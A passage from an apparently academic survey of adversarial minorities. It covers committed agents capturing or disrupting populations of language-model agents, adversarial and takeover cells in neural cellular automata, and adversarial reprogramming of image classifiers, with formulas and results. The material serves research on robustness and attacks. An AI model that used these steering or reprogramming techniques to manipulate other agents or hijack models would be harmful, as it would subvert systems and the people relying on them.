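Magistrali and Shani also tested whether honest agents could protect one another by sharing their reasons. In six matched groups, an attack raised the dismissal rate by 14 percentage points when reasons were hidden and by only 2.8 when they were visible. But even without an attack, visible reasons raised the rate from 56% to 62%, which left the groups closer to capture. All six groups were captured in both conditions, and on average capture happened slightly sooner when reasons were visible.

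### Committed agents that break up agreement

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reached conclusions that seem to contradict the work on conventions. Its agents judged factual claims, including popular myths, and each held a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Dhayalkar measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their beliefs after hearing another agent's, then fitted a rule to these measurements and used it in place of the models to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds.

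The agents did not update their beliefs by DeGroot averaging. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of updates fell outside the range between the agent's own belief and the one it had heard, including some that moved away from the other agent's view. Small biases in each exchange also added up, so with four of the models, populations came to believe false claims without any committed agents.

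Dhayalkar then held up to 10% of the agents at a belief of 0.95. This moved the population's final average by at most 0.15, but it reduced how often populations reached agreement, defined as a standard deviation below 0.12.

| Model | Runs reaching agreement, no committed agents | Runs reaching agreement, 10% committed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
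| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |

How well connected the network was explained almost none of the variation in the final average.

### How much of the conflict is real

Differences in the size of the minority account for much of the disagreement. Dhayalkar tested minorities of at most 10%. In the well-mixed populations of Passaro and colleagues, the median critical mass was above 10% for every model except Llama, whose weak conventions almost any attack could overturn. A randomly placed minority of 10% would therefore usually have failed there too. Magistrali and Shani's results also fit this explanation. They used one of Dhayalkar's models, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that two committed agents among twelve (17%) raised the dismissal rate by about eight points.

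The two studies examined different aspects of topology. Dhayalkar asked whether connectivity and the average number of neighbours predict the final average belief. Passaro and colleagues found that the largest effect came from which agents the adversary controlled within one network, which neither of Dhayalkar's measures captures. When they placed committed agents at random, the effect of the network was smaller and differed between models. The findings still conflict somewhat, because moving from a well-mixed population to a sparse one more than halved the critical mass for Phi-4.

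The task probably explains much of the rest. Neither Q nor M is correct, and an agent scores points by copying its partners. A factual claim gives an agent a reason to keep its answer, and Dhayalkar's agents earned nothing by agreeing. Magistrali and Shani's explicit rule nearly removed the influence of a committed half of the group while the model and the reward stayed the same, which supports this explanation. The reward may matter too, but none of these studies varied it alone.

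Part of the reported loss of agreement may come from the way Dhayalkar measured it. If the standard deviation covers all the agents, including the committed ones, and the honest 90% agree perfectly on a belief of 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.3) = 0.195, which counts as no agreement. The same would happen whenever the honest agents agreed on a belief below 0.55. This fits the table, where the four models with the largest losses are those whose populations reject false claims. It can't explain everything, since Llama populations accept true claims yet never reached agreement with 10% committed agents.

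The final average has a similar problem. If it includes the committed agents, they raise it even when they persuade nobody. With honest agents at 0.2, a committed tenth at 0.95 raises the average by 0.075, to 0.275. That rise is half of the largest shift that Dhayalkar reports. If the reported averages include the committed agents, the honest agents moved even less than the reported shifts.

Wording had a much larger effect than the committed agents did. Dhayalkar changed the style of the messages, for example from neutral to assertive, while keeping the network and starting beliefs the same, and the final average belief moved by up to 0.85 in populations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The committed agents held a fixed belief, and the simulations did not test an adversary that also chose its words.

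## Neural cellular automata: a few adversarial cells among many

The committed agents in populations of language models repeated a fixed choice or belief. A stronger adversary would search for the messages that mislead honest agents most, but this takes a lot of compute when every agent is a large model. The search takes much less compute in a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each run the same very small neural network. Researchers can train some cells, called adversarial cells, to steer the rest. These are the system's corrupted agents.

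### How the cells work

Each cell holds a list of numbers called its state. At every step, it reads the states in the 3 × 3 block around it and updates its own:

new state = old state + f(states in the block)

Here f is a neural network that all the cells share. No cell sees the whole grid or has information about its own position.

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) used this design to grow a picture of a lizard from a single cell. Each cell's state consists of 16 numbers. Three give the cell's colour, one shows whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so the cells can use them to pass information. The network has about 8,000 parameters. To train it, the researchers ran the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, compared the picture with the target and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Starting some runs from the results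 of earlier ones taught the cells to maintain a finished lizard, and erasing parts of the picture taught them to regrow what was missing.

*Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020) applied the automaton to a group decision. Living cells fill the strokes of a handwritten digit, and every cell has to output which digit they form together. Each cell's state now has 20 numbers: the brightness of its pixel, nine for communication, and a score for each of the ten digits. The neighbours of a cell halfway down a vertical stroke don't show whether the digit is a 1 or a 7, so information has to travel along the strokes. In the most stable version, about 95% of cells were correct after 200 steps, and all the cells agreed in 88% of digits.

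During training, the researchers also swapped in a different digit partway through. Cells that belonged to both digits kept their old states, so they had to learn to change a classification they had already reached.

### Turning every digit into an eight

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) froze the digit model's network and trained a second network of the same design to make all the cells classify every digit as an 8. In training, 10% of the cells ran the new network. These adversarial cells couldn't alter the original network and could influence their neighbours only through their own states. A cell's neighbours all read the same state, so an adversarial cell can't send them different messages, whereas a Byzantine agent can.

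The attack took about 2,000 training steps to learn, roughly a hundredth of what the original model had needed. It often worked with far fewer adversarial cells than in training, even when they made up 1% of the group. If 1% of cells are adversarial and placed at random, more than 90% of honest cells have no adversarial neighbour, so the false answer must spread mostly from one honest cell to another. When the digit is a clearly written 3, nearly all the honest cells would have answered 3 without the attack, so this is the kind of steering that strong validity forbids.

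The researchers also added adversarial cells after 200 steps and removed them 200 steps later. Most digits then returned to the right answer. The adversarial cells evidently had to keep sending misleading signals to maintain the wrong answer.

Randazzo and colleagues showed batches of example digits but gave no success rate for 1%, 10% or any other share of cells, so the 1% figure is not a measured threshold. A digit in this data set typically covers between 100 and 150 pixels, so 1% is only one or two cells. The original model also reads digits somewhat bigger than those it was trained on, so tests on larger digits could help show whether the attack needs a certain share of the cells or a fixed number. The attack also had only one target, the digit 8, which shares strokes with a 3, a 6 and a 9. An adversary that wanted every digit read as a 1 might need more cells.

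### The lizard is harder to change

Randazzo and colleagues then tried the same kind of attack on the lizard. They trained adversarial cells to remove its tail or to turn the lizard from green to red. In the tail experiment, they put no adversarial cells in the tail, so those elsewhere in the body had to remove it.

| Target | Share of adversarial cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No tail | 10% | The tail disappeared in some runs and only shrank in others; some patterns became unstable |
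| Red lizard | 10% | No effect on the original cells |
| Red lizard | 20–30% | Unstable pattern |
| Red lizard | 60% | Red at first, but unstable over longer runs |

Even the success at 60% was limited, because adversarial cells made up most of the lizard and could supply much of the red themselves. When the researchers hid them at step 500, a handful of the original cells were red. This shows that the adversarial cells could change their neighbours' colour, but not that they controlled the whole group.

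### Does readiness to change make cells easier to mislead?

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit cells were easier to steer because they must always be ready to change their answer. If someone turns a 1 into a 7 by adding a bar at the top, the cells in the lower part of the stroke have to switch from 1 to 7 in response to signals from far away, even though nothing around them has changed. An adversarial cell can imitate such signals. The lizard cells only have to build the lizard, so their training gives them no reason to respond to a signal that the target has changed.

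The explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in what they have learned to produce. The digit cells have been trained to output 8, the correct answer for about a tenth of their training examples, while the lizard cells have never produced a red lizard. The adversary may have succeeded with digits because it only had to trigger an existing behaviour, whether or not the cells had learned to change their answers.

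A direct test would be to train the digit model without swapping digits, then attack it the same way. The cells could still produce all ten answers, but their training would never have required them to change one. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* points out that such cells could pass information across the digit once, settle on an answer and stop responding. If the adversary then needed many more cells, or failed altogether, the original cells' readiness to change their answers would be the better explanation.

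Growing automata could also be used to test the two explanations. Randazzo and colleagues predict that models trained to grow many patterns will be easier to attack than the model that grows only a lizard. Confirming this would not separate the explanations, because such models have learned more outputs and may also have learned to switch between them. Comparing two existing designs could help. The model in *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025) grows one of the ten digits per run from the same starting cell, depending on a code it receives. The model in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) changes its behaviour during a run when researchers alter the goal encoded in its cells. If adversarial cells could easily steer the second model but not the first, readiness to change would probably matter more than the number of outputs learned. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

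### One matrix applied to every cell

Since a few adversarial cells had little success with the lizard, Randazzo and colleagues tried a different attack that reaches every cell but controls none of them completely. At each step, they multiplied the state x of every living cell by the same matrix A:

x → Ax

The cells kept running their original network. The matrix A is symmetric and 16 × 16, so the attacker chooses only 136 numbers. The researchers started with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and trained A until the automaton produced the picture they wanted.

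The matrix can strengthen or suppress particular combinations of the numbers in a state. For example, multiplying a number by 0.9 at every step drives it toward zero unless the cell's own updates restore it. Adding a fixed amount at every step could not do this reliably, because the number would usually keep growing.

The attack produced stable lizards that had no tail, had missing legs, or were red or blue. It worked whether it started from a single cell or a fully grown lizard. Removing the head was less successful, because the lizard also lost other details, such as the white marking on its back. The researchers suspect that the cells encode the head and this marking together, so a simple matrix can't suppress one without the other.

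The attacker can also adjust the strength of the change by replacing A with

kA + (1 − k)I

where I is the identity matrix. Setting k to 1 gives the full effect and setting it to 0 gives none. With the matrix that removes the tail, a negative k made the tail longer, though values far from zero made the lizard grow without limit. Two changes can also be combined. If A removes the tail and B removes the legs, the matrix A + B − I did nearly what the researchers wanted, but the lizard drifted up or down the grid.

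When the researchers stopped applying the matrix, the lizard returned to its normal form. The network had not changed, and it had been trained to rebuild the lizard from damaged states, so it treated the missing tail as damage and regrew it. The attack's training never included stopping the matrix, so the experiment doesn't show that a lasting change is impossible.

Later work supports the repair explanation. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) trained three versions of the lizard model, with all cells updating at once, and disturbed them by adding noise or erasing parts of the picture. The picture recovered every time. After some of the larger erasures, however, the cells' states settled into a different repeating cycle, so a normal-looking lizard may still carry an internal trace of the damage.

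An attacker who could alter the shared network would not have to keep intervening, because every cell would run the altered network and so build and maintain the new shape. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, made small, structured changes to a trained network's weights that stretched the pattern it grows horizontally or vertically. The same changes worked on other patterns grown by networks with a common base. The study was about biological development, not attacks.

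### Adversarial cells that spread

*Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata* (Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues, 2022) lets the adversarial cells multiply, whereas in the attacks on digits and lizards they stayed where the researchers put them. The model has two types of cell, original and adversarial, each with its own network, and a new cell can grow only next to a mature cell of its type. Where both types compete for a position, the cell there follows the average of the two networks. Neither type can directly switch off the other, so the adversarial cells have to send signals that make the original cells shut themselves down.

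At first, the adversarial cells never expanded, so the researchers added a training penalty for each original cell that survived. After that, a 2 × 2 square of adversarial cells placed randomly in the body was enough to take over a whole lizard and turn it red or remove its tail. Another such square turned a bug into a butterfly.

The four cells here aren't directly comparable to the 60% in the earlier experiment, where the same effect was only temporary. Four is the number of cells the adversary starts with. By the end, its cells have replaced all the original ones, so the corrupted fraction is 100% and there are no honest cells left to steer. The result shows how few corrupted agents an adversary needs at the start if corruption can spread, as it might when compromised computers infect others.

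The adversary had to start with more cells when it had less time. Cavuoti and colleagues also trained adversarial cells to preserve patterns that otherwise fall apart soon after they form. They added these cells at step 60.

| Pattern | How it normally ends | Adversarial cells at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Decays at about step 200 | A 3 × 3 square |
| Butterfly | Vanishes at about step 120 | 3% of cells |
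| Firework | Explodes at about step 140 | About 50% of cells |

They suggest that patterns which take longer to decay need fewer adversarial cells. Time can't be the only factor, since the butterfly disappears before the firework but needed far fewer adversarial cells. They point out that the butterfly's cells vanish by themselves, which leaves room for the adversarial cells, whereas the firework's cells multiply. These numbers are only rough indications of difficulty, because there are only three patterns and most results are shown as single examples.

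The adversarial network can be quite similar to the original. When the researchers penalised differences between the two networks' weights, they still found adversarial cells that turned the lizard red. The fewer cells the attack started with, the more the weights had to change.

### Possible defences and better positions

Honest cells might resist adversarial ones better if their training included misleading messages. Singh (2026), in *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained cells to agree on whether a ring had started with more 1s or more 0s. In some runs, a minority of cells used a different code, so messages between the groups arrived scrambled, with the sender's vote reversed. Cells trained with a single code became less accurate as the codes grew further apart, while cells trained with mixed codes did not. The size of the minority made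 no clear difference. But all these cells were trained to find the right answer, and an adversary would choose messages that do more harm than a fixed scrambling.

It might also help if cells could recognise their own kind. *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, 2025) added one number to each cell's state and trained living cells to hold it at a set value. Two lizard patterns growing side by side then disrupted each other less, even when both used the same value. However, the experiment included no adversary, and an adversarial cell could copy the value.

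The adversary can also improve its attack by choosing where to put its cells. Randazzo and colleagues placed theirs at random and left the search for the best positions to future work, noting that similar problems on networks are often too hard to solve exactly. Positions probably matter a great deal, as they did when committed language model agents occupied the hubs of a network. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025) built shapes from up to 197 electronic bricks that together identify the shape they form. When the researchers silenced 15% of the bricks at random, the bricks in a plane and a boat still identified their shapes fairly well. In a guitar, one silent brick in the neck could cut the two ends off from each other and lead to the wrong answer. An adversarial brick in the same place could go further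 and replace the messages between the ends with false ones. Handwritten digits also have narrow connections, so an adversary that chose its positions might succeed with one or two cells more often than the results from random placement suggest.

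## Comparison with adversarial reprogramming of neural networks

The attack on cells in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* took its name and main idea from an earlier attack that makes a trained neural network perform a task its owner never intended. The earlier attack targets a single network, so there are no participants to corrupt. The attacker does not change the network's weights and controls only its input and how its output is interpreted.

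### One pattern for every input

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, attacked image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given an image, such a classifier assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels, such as "ostrich". Suppose an attacker wants it to count the white squares in a small picture instead. The attack has three steps:

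1. The attacker places the small picture, 36 pixels wide, in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide. A coloured pattern called the adversarial program fills the frame around it.
2. The attacker assigns a label to each possible answer. For example, "white shark" stands for three squares and "ostrich" for ten.
3. The attacker feeds the network many pictures whose answers it knows, and adjusts the pattern to make the assigned labels more probable.

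In symbols, the pattern is P = tanh(W ⊙ M). W is a list of adjustable numbers, and M is 0 in the centre of the image and 1 in the frame. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range of the pixels. Training looks for the W that minimises the average of

−log Pr(h(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖²

Here X is the image with the small picture in its centre, y is the correct answer, and h(y) is the label assigned to that answer. The last term discourages large values of W, which reduces overfitting.

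After training, the attacker adds the same pattern to every new picture and translates the label the network returns. The attacker doesn't need to know the answers in advance, because the network computes them. Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers could use this to steal computing power, for example by making an online photo service solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

The attack requires a nonlinear network. In a linear model, each label's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the frame only adds a constant to it. This can make the model favour one label but can't change how it responds to the picture. Now take a small nonlinear network with an ordinary input x between −1 and 1, two program inputs a and b, and the output

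max(0, x + a) + max(0, b − x)

If a = 1 and b = −1, the second term is always 0 and the output is x + 1. If a = −1 and b = 1, the first term is always 0 and the output is 1 − x. The program therefore controls whether the output rises or falls with x by setting one of the terms to 0.

### Six classifiers and three new tasks

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six classifiers to count squares, read handwritten digits and sort small photographs into ten categories. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The last column of the table shows how well the attack worked on the same networks with random instead of trained weights.

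| Network | Counting squares | Digits | Photographs | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

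The attack works even when the new inputs don't look like photographs. When Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the digits, the trained networks still classified about 97% of them correctly. Adversarial training, a common defence that adds misleading examples to a network's training data, made almost no difference.

The pattern in the digit experiments covered about 99% of the image, but smaller ones also worked. The conference version of *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Inception V3 classified 96% of digits correctly with a pattern on 55% of the pixels, 95% with one on 24%, and 83% with one on 5%. Other tests limited the pattern to changing pixels by at most 10%, 6% or 3%, and in some the researchers hid both the pattern and a shuffled digit in an ordinary photograph. Accuracy in these tests ranged from 77% to 96%.

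### When reprogramming works

The same pattern has to work for every input, so reprogramming works better when the inputs need similar changes. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) expressed this as a formula in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*. For each input, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels that the pattern can change. If the loss were linear in those pixels, the best pattern would reduce it by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the average gradient.

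Suppose there are two pixels and two inputs, with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average gradient is (2, 0), so a shared pattern can reduce the average loss by 2. A separate pattern for each input could reduce that input's loss by 3. The ratio of these reductions, 2/3, is the alignment of the gradients. According to the formula, reprogramming should work better when alignment is high and the pattern covers more pixels.

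The similarity of the old and new tasks seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues could not reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to read Arabic digits, but they could reprogram a network trained on photographs.

The formula may not be a reliable forecast. A linear approximation is most accurate for networks that are nearly linear, and a fully linear network can't be reprogrammed at all. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, also point out that in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, accuracy correlated with alignment measured after the attack, which is too late for a prediction, but had no significant correlation with alignment measured before it.

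Englert and Lazić proved that some networks with random weights can be reprogrammed. Their networks have one hidden layer, and the new task is to tell apart noisy versions of two opposite patterns. Each hidden neuron either helps or hurts on average. The program adds a large negative number to the harmful neurons' inputs, which tends to switch those neurons off, and adds nothing to the helpful neurons' inputs. Some program has exactly this effect because the network has at least as many inputs as hidden neurons. Accuracy approaches 100% as the number of network inputs grows, provided the task doesn't become too hard too quickly.

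They also proved that training can prevent reprogramming. After unlimited training on certain simple data sets, every active neuron responds to one of only two patterns. For some new tasks, no program then does much better than guessing.

Englert and Lazić found a likely reason for the poor results on untrained networks. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić set the averages by passing 50 images of random noise through each network, then froze the networks. They also enlarged each digit to fill the image and blended it faintly with the program. The untrained Inception V3 then classified 90% of digits correctly, compared with 45% in the original experiment, and the 152-layer ResNet reached 72% instead of 10%. The blending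 may account for part of the improvement.

### From attack to adaptation method

Researchers soon used the technique to adapt models for legitimate purposes. Shepherd, in *Three Paper Thursday*, describes 2020 work by Yun-Yun Tsai, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho, who reprogrammed image classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease and melanoma, among other medical tasks. They needed only the models' responses to queries, not their weights. They also reprogrammed two commercial image services for less than $24. This takes many queries, which a provider might notice. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) tested whether an existing defence could detect them.

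Reprogramming can work better than retraining when data are scarce. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a program usually has far fewer adjustable numbers than a network has weights. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, studied how many examples it requires. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples sufficient to come within ε of the best achievable error rate is proportional to

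(cp + d)/ε²

where p is the number of adjustable numbers in the program, d measures the flexibility of the label mapping and c depends on the network. More examples can't help if the network gives the same label to inputs that need different answers, because no mapping can then separate them.

Ye and colleagues tested this by having frozen digit classifiers sort sideways digits into odd and even. When the method could rotate the images and assign each of the ten labels to either "odd" or "even", two trained networks were at least 99% accurate. Untrained networks did little better than guessing. This result doesn't contradict Englert and Lazić, since the method could choose only among four rotations and used no learned pattern.

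*Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) groups reprogramming with the written instructions people give to language models, since both change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Recent methods mostly try to use fewer resources. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) briefly uses a paid service to prepare a local model, then reprograms that model instead of the service. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) needs only one pass through the data. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) uses the original attack as a baseline for newer methods.

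Theorists have also shown that some fixed networks can compute many different functions when given the right input. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function given a suitable prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a related result for a one-layer transformer with random weights. They put a list of chosen vectors in front of the input. Each vector represents a point where the desired function's value is known, and the network outputs a weighted average of the values at points near the input. The same vectors work for every input, so they act as a program for that function. Neither result shows that an attacker could make an ordinary trained model perform any task.

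### How the two kinds of control differ

| | Corrupted agents | Adversarial program |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | Some participants and what they send | The input and the interpretation of the output |
| How to count its budget | Number or fraction of agents | Pixels changed, size of the changes, examples and queries |
| When it acts | Often after seeing honest contributions | Before the particular input is known |
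| What it obtains | Usually one chosen result | A new task, with a different answer for each input |
| How long the effect lasts | Sometimes permanently, as in a trained model | Only while the program is in the input |

A reprogramming attacker has a large advantage because it decides what the output means. It can use "ostrich" to mean ten squares, since nobody else has to understand the label. Corrupted agents, however, have to produce a result that other people will act on. The adversary in the temperature example needs to corrupt agents because privately deciding that 20 degrees means 50 wouldn't change what those people do.

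A backdoor in federated learning combines features of both columns. The adversary acts through participants, but the behaviour it implants applies to many inputs and can outlast the attack because training has changed the weights.

### Treating pixels as agents

A more exact comparison treats the network as an aggregation rule and each input coordinate, such as a pixel, as an agent that reports one number. Let u be the honest coordinates, v the corrupted ones and F(u, v) the output. A coalition of the kind in collective coin flipping sees u before it chooses v. It can obtain a result y if

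for every u, there is a v such that F(u, v) = y

An adversarial program must instead use the same v every time. To perform a task g, with h translating its answers into the network's labels, it needs

one v such that, for nearly every u, F(u, v) = h(g(u))

A coalition that reacts can always do at least as well as a fixed program on the same coordinates, because it can ignore u and send the program. Often it can do far more. In the temperature group, one agent that sees the other reports can make the mean equal any number, including the highest honest reading. Fixed reports only add a constant to the result, so no number of them could make the group calculate its highest honest reading.

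Both kinds of control are possible under another rule, but they require very different numbers of coordinates. Suppose the input consists of ten data bits and a table of 1,024 bits. The data bits, read as a binary number, point to one entry in the table, and the rule outputs that entry. An adversary that fixes the whole table in advance can make the rule perform any yes-or-no task on the data. Fewer program bits would not be enough under any rule, because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tasks and k bits have only 2ᵏ settings. Full reprogramming therefore requires control of 1,024 of the 1,034 coordinates, or 99%. To force one chosen output, an adversary that can read an honest table needs to control only the ten data bits, about 1%. It sets them to point to an entry with the value it wants, which fails only if no entry has that value.

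An attacker can also easily steer real networks by adjusting a few coordinates in response to the input. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that changing about m coordinates is usually enough to move an input into any of m classes. The networks they study are piecewise linear, so for small changes the m confidence scores are linear functions of the input. The attacker can therefore generally set all m scores by adjusting m coordinates. The attacker repeats this in small steps, always changing the same coordinates, until the scores match those of an example from the desired class.

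In a test on a digit classifier, changing the same 11 of 784 pixels (1.4%) in different ways could switch the classification of a digit to any other digit. But the attacker had to see the digit first, and the argument allows pixel values outside the normal range. Some of the power of a few coordinates may come from having no limit on their values, as with unlimited temperature reports.

Committed agents are the closest counterpart to an adversarial program because they also fix their contributions in advance. But in a yes-or-no majority vote, they can only change how many honest votes each side needs to win.

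### Why thresholds don't carry over

The main obstacle to corrupting a group is gaining control of separate participants, which the comparison with pixels leaves out. A reprogramming attacker submits the whole image, including the digit in the middle, so it already controls every pixel and restricts the program to the frame by choice. Elsayed and colleagues say they left the centre clear only to make the pictures easier to understand. Their result with 5% of the pixels therefore measures how small a program can be, not how many independent parties an attacker must corrupt.

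A fraction of pixels also means something different from a fraction of agents. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of pixels without adding any independent information. Voting rules usually treat all agents alike, while a network may depend heavily on some pixels and hardly at all on others. The condition in Englert and Lazić's proof compares the number of inputs with the number of neurons and does not depend on the honest share.

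The one-third limit for Byzantine agreement arises because corrupted agents can tell different recipients different things. A single network takes one input and gives one output, so there are no separate recipients to send conflicting messages to. The one-half limit for a median comes from a rule designed to resist outliers, and an ordinary classifier has no such rule.

*When Neurons Fail* (2017) treats a neural network as a distributed system in which each neuron is a process that may become Byzantine. This model is closer to a group of agents, but its adversary interferes with the network's own computation, which reprogramming leaves intact. The paper also assumes a limit on the values a Byzantine neuron can transmit.

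### Adversarial cells as an intermediate case

Adversarial cells in a neural cellular automaton resemble both adversarial reprogramming and corrupted agents in a distributed system. As in reprogramming, researchers train the attack in advance against a frozen rule, which the honest cells follow. But the adversary controls some of the cells, so its budget is the share it controls, and those cells respond to their neighbours at every step.

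The adversarial cells made the others classify every digit as an 8, which is also closer to steering than to reprogramming. Reprogramming would have made the honest cells perform a new task, such as using two of the ten labels to show whether a digit was odd or even. The matrix that altered every lizard cell in the same way was more like an adversarial program, because it was fixed in advance and didn't depend on controlling particular cells. Neither attack on the cells had a reliably lasting effect. Reprogramming doesn't last either, but a reprogrammed classifier returns to normal as soon as the pattern is gone, because it keeps no memory between inputs, whereas the cells have to correct their states step by step.
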